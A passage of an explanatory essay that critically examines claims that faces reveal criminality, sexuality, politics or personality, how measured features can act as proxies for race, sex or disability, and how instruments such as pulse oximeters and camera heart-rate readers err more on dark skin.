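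Hashemi and Hall acknowledged that the pictures came from different sources but thought the effect was negligible in most cases. Bowyer's team tested how much such differences could affect the results. They trained a simple classifier to separate 1,721 mugshots from 1,721 pictures of people in a public collection gathered from everyday settings, and it reached 96% accuracy on pictures not used in training. When they ran it on 689 faces from a third collection, of people who had probably never been convicted of a crime, it classed 63% of them as criminals.

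Hashemi and Hall later retracted their paper, but the retraction notice gives a different reason, that they had not asked an ethics committee for approval. A reader who knew only the notice might think the 97% accuracy figure was still valid.

Bowyer and his co-authors propose that journals reject any such study in which the photographs for each label come from a different source. They also suggest better experiments, such as comparing identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or two similar-looking members of a sports team cropped from the same group photograph. One study of human judges took all its photographs from the same source, and the judges did slightly better than chance, so there may be a faint signal. It could come from expression, grooming, poverty or the preferences of courts as easily as from any tendency to commit crimes.

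### Sexual orientation and dating photographs

Michal Kosinski, a Stanford researcher who says he wants to warn people about the technology, has much stronger evidence that faces reveal private traits. In 2017 he and Yilun Wang released a study of photographs from a dating site. According to Undark's *Facing Facts* (2017), their program could identify with high accuracy which of two strangers was gay and which was straight. It also identified gay people in Facebook photographs, but it was less accurate with straight people and classified some of them as gay.

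Picking out the gay person from a pair is much easier than judging one person alone, because exactly one of the pair is known to be gay. Someone trying to expose gay people wouldn't have that information. In an invented example, a rather good classifier is applied to 1,000 men, 50 of whom are gay, and flags 80% of the gay men and 20% of the straight men. It flags 40 gay men and 190 straight men, so a flagged man has a 17% chance of being gay. Kosinski is right that a hostile government might still find this useful for deciding whom to investigate, and in a country that imprisons gay people, all 230 flagged men would have reason to be afraid.

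It is also unclear what the program detected. Kosinski and Wang wrote that gay men and lesbians had "gender-atypical features", as one would expect if hormones before birth influenced both the face and sexuality. But the composite face of a gay man had glasses. Kosinski suggested that this might reflect fashion, or that something else in the face was correlated with wearing glasses. Fashion is the more plausible explanation, and it has nothing to do with hormones.

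People also choose their dating photographs to attract a particular kind of partner. In one of the first studies of this kind, Scientific American reports, human judges guessed sexual orientation correctly 58% of the time from dating photographs, but only 52% of the time from pictures of men that their friends had posted. Judges who guessed whether people were rich or poor were right 57% of the time with dating photographs and 51.5% with photographs taken under standard conditions. In both cases, judges lost about three-quarters of their advantage over guessing when people hadn't chosen the photographs of themselves. A program may pick up more than a human judge, so it might not lose as much, but the drop shows how much information people put into a picture of themselves.

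### Politics without make-up

Kosinski next studied political views in a sample of 1,085,795 faces, mostly from a dating site, according to PsyPost's *Facial Recognition Technology Can Predict a Person's Political Orientation with 72% Accuracy*. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021) announced that the program could predict a person's ideology correctly 72% of the time, compared with 55% for humans. But the 72% measures how often the program could tell which was which when comparing one conservative with one liberal, the same kind of index the National Research Council used for the polygraph. If the scores follow bell curves and the two groups are equally large, the program would classify about 66% of individuals correctly.

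Critics could still answer that liberals and conservatives choose different photographs. Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023) controlled for this, as the criminality researchers should have done, in *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images*. They photographed 591 people at an American university. The participants removed their jewellery and make-up, shaved, pulled back their hair, put on black T-shirts and looked straight at the camera with neutral expressions. Software turned each face into 256 numbers, and a simple statistical model used these to predict how liberal the person was on a questionnaire. For each prediction, the model was trained only on the other participants. The researchers also removed any part of the political score that age, sex and ethnicity could explain.

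The correlation between predicted and questionnaire scores was 0.22. The table converts this and the study's other correlations into the share of people the predictions would place in the correct half if everyone were split into a more liberal and a more conservative half. The conversion assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true of these mostly liberal students.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation | Placed in the correct half |
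|---|---|---|
| One human rater looking at the face | 0.02 | 51% |
| Average of 11 human raters | 0.21 | 57% |
| Program using the face | 0.22 | 57% |
| Age, sex and ethnicity, without the face | 0.23 | 57% |
| Program plus age, sex and ethnicity | 0.31 | 60% |

Guessing would score 50%. Kosinski and colleagues say that a neutral face predicts a person's politics about as well as a job interview predicts job performance, with a correlation of 0.20. The comparison is accurate, but the correlation is weak in both cases. Another of their figures better shows how well the program can predict one person's views. Using the face reduced the typical error by 2.4% compared with assuming that everyone holds average views.

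The claim that people do as well as the program is weaker. A single rater did no better than chance. The 0.21 comes from the 145 faces that had at least 11 ratings, and it was the highest of 15 figures, one for each number of raters. With 13 raters the correlation fell back to 0.02. Kosinski and colleagues rightly explain that the figures for larger numbers of raters are unreliable because few faces had so many ratings, but this also applies to the 0.21. If one rater's true correlation is 0.02, averaging 11 raters with independent errors can raise it only to about 0.07 (0.02 × √11). One rater's true correlation may be somewhat higher than 0.02, and a large new sample would settle the matter.

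The program's result is harder to explain away, because it was much the same when the researchers included only white participants. Skin and eye colour did not predict political orientation. The only simple feature that did was the size of the lower face, which tended to be smaller in liberals. The model also worked on official portraits of 3,401 politicians in the United States, Britain and Canada, although the correlation fell to 0.13.

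Kosinski and colleagues describe three ways such a link could arise. Facial appearance may affect psychology, for example if people treat a boy with a large jaw as a leader and he comes to act like one. A common cause, such as genes or childhood conditions, may affect both. Psychology may also affect appearance, through diet, drinking or years of smiling. Their experiment cannot show which of these explains the link. It also does not rule out ancestry, because "white" covers people whose families came from very different places and may have passed on both their features and their politics. The researchers call their own treatment of ethnicity simplistic.

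This is much better evidence than the criminality studies provide, and it counts against the claim that a face contains no information about its owner's views. But a political party that used the program to sort strangers would put more than four in ten of them in the wrong group.

### Personality and pay

*AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict careers from photographs. It used a program to estimate five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 graduates of American business schools. The program was trained on data from volunteers who submitted photographs and answered a personality questionnaire. Its estimates correlated with their answers at between 0.14 and 0.36, so they accounted for 2% to 13% of the variation in those answers.

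The researchers then tested whether these estimates predicted success. They compared the fifth of men whose estimated personalities were most favourable for pay with the least favourable fifth. After controlling for race, age, attractiveness, business school and features of the photograph such as glasses and smiling, the first group earned 4.3% more in their first job. For women the gap was 4.7%. For a man earning the sample average of about $155,000, 4.3% is under $7,000, whereas pay among the middle half of the men ranged from about $89,000 to $179,000. Guenzel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the variation remains unexplained.

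The pay figures are estimates. The company that supplied them infers pay from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority, without seeing anyone's contract. The study is therefore more about which jobs people get than what they are paid for doing those jobs well. In a 2026 version, Guenzel and colleagues also report that people tend to enter occupations that value their estimated traits, and earn more when their traits and occupation match.

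Some of the graduates also had pictures in their business school's directory, taken on average eight years before the LinkedIn ones, and the program's estimates from the two were close. So the program probably measures something fairly stable about how a person looks or presents himself, not just features of one photograph. But this need not be personality. If employers prefer a certain kind of face, that face will predict a good job even if the people who have it are no more conscientious than anyone else. Controlling for attractiveness removes only part of this problem, since a man can look competent without being handsome.

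Guenzel and colleagues say they do not advocate screening applicants this way, even if the predictions are accurate, and they call it "statistical discrimination in its most fundamental form". An employer could adjust the program to select equal shares of each race and sex, but the program would still reject individual men for their faces. They add that a man who worked hard to become more conscientious might get no credit, because his face would look the same.

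### Why people agree about faces

Faces do affect how people are treated. The psychologist Alexander Todorov writes in Chicago Booth's *Why Reading Faces Is a Dangerous Game* that chief executives who look competent tend to be paid more, though they are not necessarily better at the job. Borrowers who look trustworthy are more likely to get loans, and at lower interest rates. Such impressions can also lengthen a prison sentence. People need only a tenth of a second to form them, according to Scientific American. Charles Darwin nearly missed his voyage on the Beagle because the captain thought his nose showed a lack of determination.

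People's impressions of faces also agree to a striking degree. Wu and Zhang took this agreement as a reason to ask whether the impressions were true, and cited Todorov's research in support. But Todorov thinks the claims of the new physiognomy are "almost as exaggerated" as those of earlier centuries. His laboratory built models that predict an average person's impression of a face, and can alter a face to make it look more or less trustworthy. People can share an impression because they share a stereotype, much as people who have seen the same films agree on what a pirate looks like.

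Such a model can be accurate without revealing anything about the person in the photograph. Wu and Zhang's next study used pictures of women that young Chinese men had associated with words such as "sweet" and "pompous". Wu told Undark that the study concluded "NOTHING about the validity of these perceptions". *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026), which describes a newer system for predicting apparent personality, includes a similar disclaimer. When the system's developers mapped the parts of the face that influenced each prediction, the maps for most pairs of traits correlated above 0.90. The system used almost the same areas around the eyes, nose and mouth whatever trait it was predicting.

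A stereotype can also affect labels that look like facts, such as convictions. Suppose 1,000 defendants look untrustworthy and 1,000 look trustworthy, and 500 in each group are guilty. Courts convict 90% of the guilty in both groups, but they convict 20% of the innocent defendants who look untrustworthy and only 10% of the innocent ones who look trustworthy. That makes 550 convictions in the untrustworthy-looking group and 500 in the other. A program trained on these convictions would learn to treat an untrustworthy face as a sign of crime, although both groups have the same number of guilty people. If judges then consulted the program, they would have a reason to convict still more people with such faces, and those convictions would seem to confirm the link in the next set of training data.

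Wu and Zhang showed 50 students the typical faces their analysis produced and found that the students' sense of who looked criminal agreed with the labels. They presented this agreement as support for their findings, but one would also expect it if the police, the courts and the students shared a stereotype, or if the students found relaxed faces less threatening.

Faception, an Israeli firm, advertised that it could spot terrorists and paedophiles from their faces. Its chief executive, Shai Gilboa, told Undark that the system was unbiased because "we have no measures of color or race". But a system that leaves race out of its inputs can still learn stereotypes about faces from its labels. Gilboa would not say what data had trained the system. The company's marketing depicted a terrorist with a knitted cap and a goatee, which he called a design decision. None of the studies he supplied tested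 the company's claims.

### Prediction without a theory

Most of these researchers do not claim to know why a face should be related to a crime or a career. They let the program find a pattern and take its accuracy as proof that the connection is real. In 2024, Mel Andrews, Andrew Smart and Abeba Birhane criticised this reliance on prediction without theory and gave the return of physiognomy as an example of the harm it does. The program that Guenzel and colleagues used has drawn the same criticism. Briefly's *AI Face Analysis Used to Predict MBA Pay* notes that the paper introducing it is one of about two dozen that have been cited as "ML-laundered", a term for bad science that machine learning has made respectable.

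A defender can reply that a prediction may be useful before anyone understands why it works. Sailors predicted the tides long before Newton explained them, but they had centuries of observations from the same harbours and could check their predictions every day. Someone who applies a face-reading program to new people usually has no such check, and without a theory they cannot tell in advance where the pattern will fail.

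Goring's English thieves, for example, really were shorter than other Englishmen, and a modern program would have found and used this pattern. Goring attributed the difference to how police and social class select who ends up in prison, so he had reason to expect it to vary from place to place. Driver reports that English criminals did differ markedly in stature from criminals in Scotland and New South Wales. Nobody has a comparable explanation for the link between politics and the lower face. The correlation for politicians was 0.15 in the United States and 0.08 in Britain, and no one can yet say what it would be in Japan or among fifty-year-old American factory workers.

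## Can measured features carry race, sex or disability without naming them?

The head of Faception defended its face-reading system by saying it had no measure of race. The user with the interview clip offers the same assurance by limiting the inputs to blink rate, gaze and jaw tension. But a list of inputs doesn't settle what a model can work out from them. A bank that deletes race from its loan records but keeps postcodes can still favour white applicants where black and white people live in different districts.

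Measurements of the face and voice can reveal a protected trait, just as a postcode can. Men's voices are on average much lower than women's, so pitch is a good indication of sex. Parkinson's disease often makes people blink less and stiffens their faces, and many autistic people avoid eye contact. A model that used the user's three features could therefore treat people with these conditions differently, even if the camera measured everyone equally well and the data had no entry for disability.

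### What makes a feature a proxy

Nearly everyone condemns proxy discrimination, in which a feature stands in for a protected trait, but *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) shows that they disagree about what counts as a proxy.

Under the broadest definition, a feature is a proxy for race if it is statistically associated with race. This is easy to check but covers far too much, since almost any interesting fact about people has at least a weak correlation with race. Whether a feature is a proxy also depends on which population is examined. Tschantz imagines a feature that has no correlation with race in the world as a whole, a strong correlation in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. An auditor who looked at enough features and enough places could accuse nearly any program of using proxies.

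Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, add a causal condition. To count as a proxy, a feature must be strongly associated with the trait, and changing it while holding the other inputs fixed must be able to change the output. Suppose postcodes 1 and 2 are mostly white, and 3 and 4 mostly black. A bank that lends only in 1 and 2 uses postcode as a proxy for race, but one that lends only in 1 and 3 does not, even though it could have inferred race from the same field. Datta and colleagues also require the proxy and the trait to predict each other, so the proxy is the division of postcodes into mostly white and mostly black ones, not the postcode itself.

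Their definition covers a bank that favours white postcodes and hides this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline. The approval rates for black and white applicants then match, so only someone who inspected the program would find the step that sorts applicants by race.

The law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) put more weight on why the feature is useful. In their view, proxy discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking feature disproportionately harms a protected group and gets its predictive power from its correlation with the protected trait. Prince (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a car insurer that records whether customers shop at a men's clothing store. Shopping there doesn't affect how anyone drives, but it predicts claims because it predicts sex, which in turn predicts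 claims. If a feature predicts claims independently of sex but also correlates with sex, Prince and Schwarcz would call any resulting harm indirect discrimination but not proxy discrimination, as *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) explains.

One can write the extreme case of their account as an equation. Let T be the protected trait, F the feature and Y the label that the model learns to predict. F is purely a proxy if it helps to predict Y when T is missing, but

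P(Y | F, T) = P(Y | T)

so that for anyone who already knows the trait, the feature adds nothing. Most real features fall somewhere between this and complete independence from the trait.

None of these accounts requires a prejudiced programmer. A learning program uses whatever predicts its label, so if a protected trait predicts the label but is missing from the data, the program will tend to use substitutes for it. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson calls this the proxy problem. In *Algorithmic Bias* (2020) she argues that human bias can arise in a similar way, from habits of thought that seem harmless. A landlord who has never consciously thought about race may still distrust applicants from certain streets.

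People can also choose proxies deliberately. Tschantz describes an employer who wants staff with low medical bills and so looks for applicants willing to gather shopping carts. The employer asks nothing about illness or disability, but people who cannot walk far will rule themselves out.

### Many weak clues

Deleting a feature that reveals race achieves little if the remaining features together still reveal it. Suppose a feature correctly indicates which of two equally large groups a person belongs to 60% of the time, which is not much better than a coin toss. The majority result from 25 such features is right about 85% of the time if their errors are independent within each group. With 101 features it is right about 98% of the time, and deleting any one of them makes almost no difference.

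Real features carry overlapping information, so the gain is usually smaller than this. But a program can use many features. The one Kosinski used to predict political views turned each face into 256 numbers, and a photograph contains many thousands of pixels.

A feature may even reveal a trait only when combined with another. Tschantz points out that the language someone speaks at home is much more informative about whether they are an immigrant when combined with the country they live in. A programmer who checked each feature separately could approve both and still give the model a good way to identify immigrants.

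### Race in an X-ray

Medical imaging provides striking evidence that measurements can carry race. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to do it, using patients' self-reported race. The table gives the networks' scores on the index used earlier for the polygraph, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. It also shows how well various facts about the patients predict race without any image.

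| Basis of the prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| X-rays | 0.91–0.99 |
| CT scans of the chest | 0.87–0.96 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |

The lower rows show tests of the obvious explanations, such as that the networks were detecting average differences in weight and disease between black and white patients. Together, these facts predict race far less well than the images do. The networks also recognised race in patients with no recorded disease. Darkening the brightest parts of the chest X-rays, to hide differences in bone density, left the score for black patients at about 0.95.

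Gichoya and colleagues then degraded the images to find out where the information was. Shrinking chest X-rays to 160 by 160 pixels kept the score above 0.95, and even 4 by 4 pixel images did better than chance. Adding noise lowered the score to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. One filter removed the large shapes and kept only fine texture. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that the radiologists on the team could not tell that some of the filtered pictures were X-rays, yet a network could still identify race from them.

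Banerjee and colleagues also divided each chest X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one square left the score at 0.90 or 0.91, and a network that had only one square from the top row scored 0.87 or 0.88. They found no part of the image they could delete to remove race and leave the rest usable. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe a later study by Banerjee's colleague John Burns and others. It found that one can identify race from just the number of pixels of each shade of grey in an X-ray, without knowing their positions.

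Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social and legal category, and they could not say what the networks had detected. These results do not show that races differ biologically in some way that doctors have overlooked. Other researchers suspect that the networks pick up on how hospitals take the X-rays. Sutariya and Petersen cite evidence that the patient's position contributes a good deal, and *RadDiff* (2026), which used AI to describe differences between sets of X-rays in words, concludes that the causes are largely non-biological. Gichoya's networks still identified race when all the images came from a single hospital or type of machine, so differences between hospitals cannot be the whole explanation.

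If a hospital tends to X-ray black patients lying down and white patients standing up, a model that responds to posture could give the two groups different diagnoses, even though posture is not a racial characteristic. The cause of the difference may not matter much to the patients.

### Eyes and hearts

Photographs of the back of the eye also carry information about sex. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017) describes models trained on such photographs from 284,335 patients to predict risk factors for heart disease, including sex and age. The models distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97 and estimated age with an average error of about three years. Someone who collected these photographs to check for heart disease would therefore also be collecting information about sex and age, even without asking patients for it.

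Results for heart images are more mixed. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks on ultrasound videos from one medical centre and tested them at another. The networks scored 0.85 for sex but only 0.63 to 0.71 for race. Doctors already know that men's and women's hearts differ in structure, whereas standard ultrasound measurements hardly vary by race.

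Duffy and colleagues then showed that a network can appear to recognise race by detecting something else, without finding any racial difference in the heart. They trained networks to separate white patients from others, and varied how many of the white patients were men. When both groups had the same share of men, the score was 0.57. As the training set got closer to one in which every white patient was a man and every other patient a woman, the score approached 0.84, the score for detecting sex. A list of the patients' other illnesses, without any video, predicted whether they were white with a score of 0.62.

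*An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024) reports that networks can distinguish black from white patients with very high accuracy from magnetic resonance images of the heart. The networks relied mainly on fat under the skin and on flaws in the images. Removing the heart from the images confirmed that most of the information about race lay outside it. The paper suggests cropping the images around the heart before training other models on them.

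### Does a model use what it could detect?

Researchers had trained all these networks to find race or sex, but a network trained to detect disease can also retain information about race. Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease in chest X-rays. They then added a small final layer and trained only that layer to predict race from the features the network already computed. It scored 0.86 for black patients.

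Sutariya and Petersen argue, correctly, that this doesn't show the network used race in its diagnoses. A network can encode race without using it, just as a witness can remember a car's colour without letting it affect whom he blames for the crash. Their own diagnostic model, trained with several precautions against bias, scored only about 0.64 on the same test for race. They also cite Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found that X-ray models trained to detect a single disease encoded race about as much as a network trained on ordinary photographs. If so, learning to diagnose added little or nothing to how much the models encoded race.

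Some evidence does suggest that medical models use race, sex and age as shortcuts. MIT News (2024) reports that the models best at predicting these traits also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. But a model that extracts more information of every kind could show both patterns without one causing the other, so developers have to test whether a given model uses race.

### How an arrest record passes race to a feature

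A proxy for group membership can help a learning program predict its labels whenever those labels differ between groups. Suppose groups A and B have 5,000 members each and offend equally often, but the police watch A more closely, so they arrest 8% of A and 4% of B. Feature F, perhaps a habit of raising one eyebrow, is common in the region where most of A grew up but has no link to offending. Group A makes up 80% of the people with F and 20% of those without it.

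A developer trains a model to predict arrest from F. The data contain no information about who belongs to which group.

| | Members of A | Members of B | Arrests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 people with F | 4,000 | 1,000 | 320 + 40 = 360 | 7.2% |
| 5,000 people without F | 1,000 | 4,000 | 80 + 160 = 240 | 4.8% |

The model scores people with a raised eyebrow at 7.2% and everyone else at 4.8%, so it rates the first group as 50% riskier. These scores match the arrest rates exactly, but they are wrong as predictions of offending, because people with and without a raised eyebrow offend at the same rate. If the police used the model to decide whom to investigate and chose everyone with a raised eyebrow, they would investigate 80% of the innocent people in A and 20% of those in B.

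The average score is 6.72% in A and 5.28% in B. The model therefore reproduces about a third of the gap in arrests through F, or 1.44 of the 4 percentage points. Measuring more features would make this model more biased. With enough of them to identify the groups almost perfectly, the scores would approach 8% and 4%, just as if the developer had included group membership in the data. The 1,000 members of B who raise an eyebrow are also harmed, although the police had never singled them out before.

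### When cost stands in for health

Something very similar happened with a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, with access to its inputs, scores and the patients' medical records, which outsiders rarely get. The program's developers had left race out. The program used insurance claims to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, on the assumption that expensive patients need the most care.

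At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, black patients had on average 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients (4.8 against 3.8). They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. But their costs were about the same, so the software predicted costs equally well for both groups despite their difference in health.

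The fault lay in using cost as the label, because black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting transport or time off work, distrust of doctors, and doctors who treat black patients differently. They calculated that if patients on either side of the cut-off had been equally ill, the black share of those who automatically qualified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

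The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was better at finding ill patients but worse at finding expensive ones. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

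The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. After the researchers and the company replaced cost with a label that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The result is encouraging, and it also shows how little deleting race had achieved. A hospital can use diagnoses and blood tests instead of costs, but the police have no comparable record of the crimes they never discovered. A developer who accepts that arrests are a bad label may therefore have nothing better to use. Obermeyer and colleagues mention policing programs, which learn from recorded crime and so partly from where the police look.

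### Features that correlate with race and still matter

A defender of measurement can fairly object that many relevant facts differ between groups. In the same study, black patients' blood pressure averaged 130, against 127 for white patients. A hospital that stopped measuring blood pressure because it correlates with race would miss people at risk of a stroke, and more of them would be black.

Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant, which is more common in some races than in others. Doctors use the test because the variant causes sickle-cell anaemia, so it would be odd to call the variant a proxy for race. He mentions a stricter definition by Kraemer and colleagues, which counts a feature as a proxy only if the protected trait predicts the outcome better than the feature does. Race predicts the disease less well than the variant does, so the variant is not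 a proxy under this definition.

Johnson raises the more general difficulty that discouraging people or programs from relying on proxies may make their judgements less accurate. She thinks no purely technical solution exists, because someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and for what. Datta and colleagues similarly leave it to people to judge which uses of a proxy are acceptable. With enough inputs, one can predict almost any protected trait, so a rule against every set of features that predicts race would forbid most machine learning.

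How much accuracy is lost depends on the method. Sutariya and Petersen tried two ways of confining a model to the lungs and tested both on images from another hospital. Blacking out everything but the lungs and a margin around them cut the score for detecting race from 0.623 to 0.566, but also cut the diagnostic score from 0.742 to 0.696. Cropping each image to a rectangle around the lungs reduced the race score less, to 0.593, but hardly affected the diagnostic score, which was 0.738. Cropping did not change the race score on images from the hospital that supplied the training data, which limits what a developer can expect from it. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), by Datta and colleagues, describes another method, which finds the step in a program that acts as a proxy and changes only that step. They report that the repaired programs remained acceptably accurate.

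Accuracy is a weaker defence when the label is flawed. Removing F from the arrest model would make it worse at predicting arrests but no worse at predicting crime. A company that objects to losing accuracy should first have to say what its model is predicting.

### Telling a proxy from a relevant feature

The equation given earlier suggests a test for whether a feature is purely a proxy, which is to compare people with and without the feature within each group. In the arrest example, 8% of A's members and 4% of B's are arrested, whether or not they have F. F helps predict arrests only by indicating which group a person probably belongs to, so it is purely a proxy. The sickle-cell variant is not purely a proxy, because people who inherit it from both parents are far more likely to have the disease than people of the same race who don't.

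Prince and Schwarcz propose a remedy based on this comparison. A developer includes the protected trait when fitting the model, so that other features gain no weight from predicting that trait, and then ignores the trait when scoring people. In the arrest example, F would get no weight, and everyone would get the average score of 6%.

But the test is only as good as the label. Suppose some members of A live on a street the police patrol every night, and are arrested more often than the rest of A as a result. Their address predicts arrest within the group, so it passes the test, even if they commit no more crimes than the rest of A. Detecting this problem requires evidence about offending that doesn't come from arrests.

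Another test is to change the feature and see whether the model's output changes. Kusner and Loftus (*The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, 2020, in a course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood) ask what would have happened if a person's protected trait had been different. For example, a researcher could send doctors two patient profiles that are identical except for a name more common in one ethnic group. This is harder with a face or voice. Editing an interview clip to make a man appear to be of another race would alter thousands of pixels, and the researcher could not be sure which of them had changed the output. Kusner and Loftus add that data alone usually cannot show what caused them, so the researcher also has to defend assumptions about how race affects the other features.

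An auditor can also compare results between groups, but the choice of measure matters. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 models that read chest X-rays. In one hospital's data, 107 showed a significant racial difference in the false positive rate, but none showed one on the index that runs from 0.5 to 1, which measures how well a model ranks ill people above healthy ones within each group. If everyone in one group gets somewhat higher scores, the ranking can be just as good, but a single cut-off for both groups will flag more healthy people in that group.

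Nearly all of these tests require the auditor to know each person's protected trait. A company that has never recorded race may believe that its model ignores race but have no way to check. Prince and Schwarcz therefore suggest that the law might require firms to collect and disclose such data. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a law article, argues that people who sue over an algorithm can hold its owners accountable only if they can get the data to test it.

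A job applicant may have good reason not to want an employer to have a record of her epilepsy, whatever the employer promises to do with it. A developer can reduce the risk by asking volunteers for such information, storing it separately, and using it only to train and test the model, since the finished model doesn't need it to score anyone. Some people will still refuse, and the results may then be less reliable for the groups with the most reason to be wary.

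The user with the interview clip cannot run any of these tests. They would need hundreds of similar clips, information about the race, sex and disabilities of the people in them, and better evidence of who was guilty than arrest or conviction records.

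## Do the instruments and labels work equally well for everyone?

Even if the same rule applies to everyone, which is the user's third premise, it can make bigger errors about some people than others. The rule that accepted every height stated on a dating website did this. Using an instrument to take the measurements can lead to the same problem if it is more accurate for some people than for others.

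### Oxygen readings and dark skin

The pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a fingertip, is the best-studied example of a sensor that works differently on different skin, although it has nothing to do with emotion or guilt. It is well studied because a blood test can show how wrong each reading is.

The clip uses red and infrared light. Blood rich in oxygen absorbs less red light, and each heartbeat pushes more blood into the finger, so the light that reaches the detector rises and falls. The device calculates

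R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) / (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

and looks up the oxygen level for that value of R on a curve derived from experiments. Dividing by the steady light should cancel out anything that doesn't pulse, including skin colour, but it does so imperfectly. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs more red light than infrared. The lamps also emit a range of wavelengths, so melanin changes the mix of light that reaches the blood. Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, tested this on pigs with both dark and pale patches of skin, which let them compare the two in the same animal. In pigmented skin, the red signal responded less to changes in oxygen.

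In a set of American hospital readings from 2020, oximeters showed blood oxygen saturation of 92% to 96%, but a blood test taken within ten minutes sometimes showed less than 88%. This happened in 11.7% of such readings for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists several other studies in which oximeters missed low oxygen two or three times as often in Black patients, and one notable exception.

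Race is a crude proxy for skin colour, so Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin colour with an instrument. They tested five oximeter models that the National Health Service had supplied for home use during the covid-19 pandemic on 903 patients in English intensive care units. At the same true oxygen level, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light. The health service had told patients to seek help at 94% or below, so even this small difference can move a reading above the threshold. When the true level was 92% or less, the devices showed more than 94% in 1% to 27% of readings for light skin and 8% to 62% for dark skin, depending on the model.

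The same shift reduced false alarms among patients with dark skin. All five devices read too low when oxygen was high, so a higher reading could be more accurate. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) describes a similar pattern at a San Francisco hospital. Martin and colleagues therefore reject the simple view that oximeters work worse on dark skin. Patients with dark skin are more likely to miss treatment they need, while patients with light skin are more likely to get treatment they don't need. A guilt detector with this kind of error would flag more innocent people in one group and miss more guilty people in the other.

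Some of the evidence is weaker or points the other way. Martin and colleagues mention a study of 400 hospital patients that found no effect, although it used a subjective scale of skin colour. In *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation*, Singh (2024) pooled 23 studies and found average overestimates of 0.7 points for light skin and 1.3 for dark. He thought these might not matter clinically, but the English results show that differences of this size can matter a great deal near a cut-off. Whether they harm patients is less certain, and *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* describes the evidence as only suggestive.

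Regulators have been slow to respond. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended testing on varied skin in 2013 but did not require it. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the agency's clearance summaries since 2016 contained any term relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is a draft of stricter but still non-binding advice. According to Martin and colleagues, it recommends at least 150 test participants, whereas the international standard specifies 10 and doesn't mention skin tone. But a difference of 1.5 points between light and dark skin, about the largest they found, would be acceptable under the draft. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FDA put the final version on its second-tier list for the coming year. A month later, Healthcare in Europe's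 *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reported that scoring based on oximeters identified about 20% fewer breathing interruptions in Black participants than in white ones, which could make the Black participants' sleep apnoea look milder than it was.

### Heart rate from a watch or a camera

A supposed stress or lie detector is more likely to use heart rate than blood oxygen. Watches and cameras measure the pulse from tiny changes in the light skin reflects. Darker skin absorbs more of this light, so the camera gets a weaker signal, which a nod or a flickering lamp can more easily obscure.

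Nowara, McDuff and Veeraraghavan, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Skin Type and Gender*, combined three sets of videos covering 73 people. With one standard method, the average error in heart rate was 3.2 beats a minute for the second-darkest of six skin types and 13.6 for the darkest. Only two people had the darkest type, so the 13.6 figure is very uncertain. The average errors for women and men were much closer, at 4.5 and 3.8 beats a minute.

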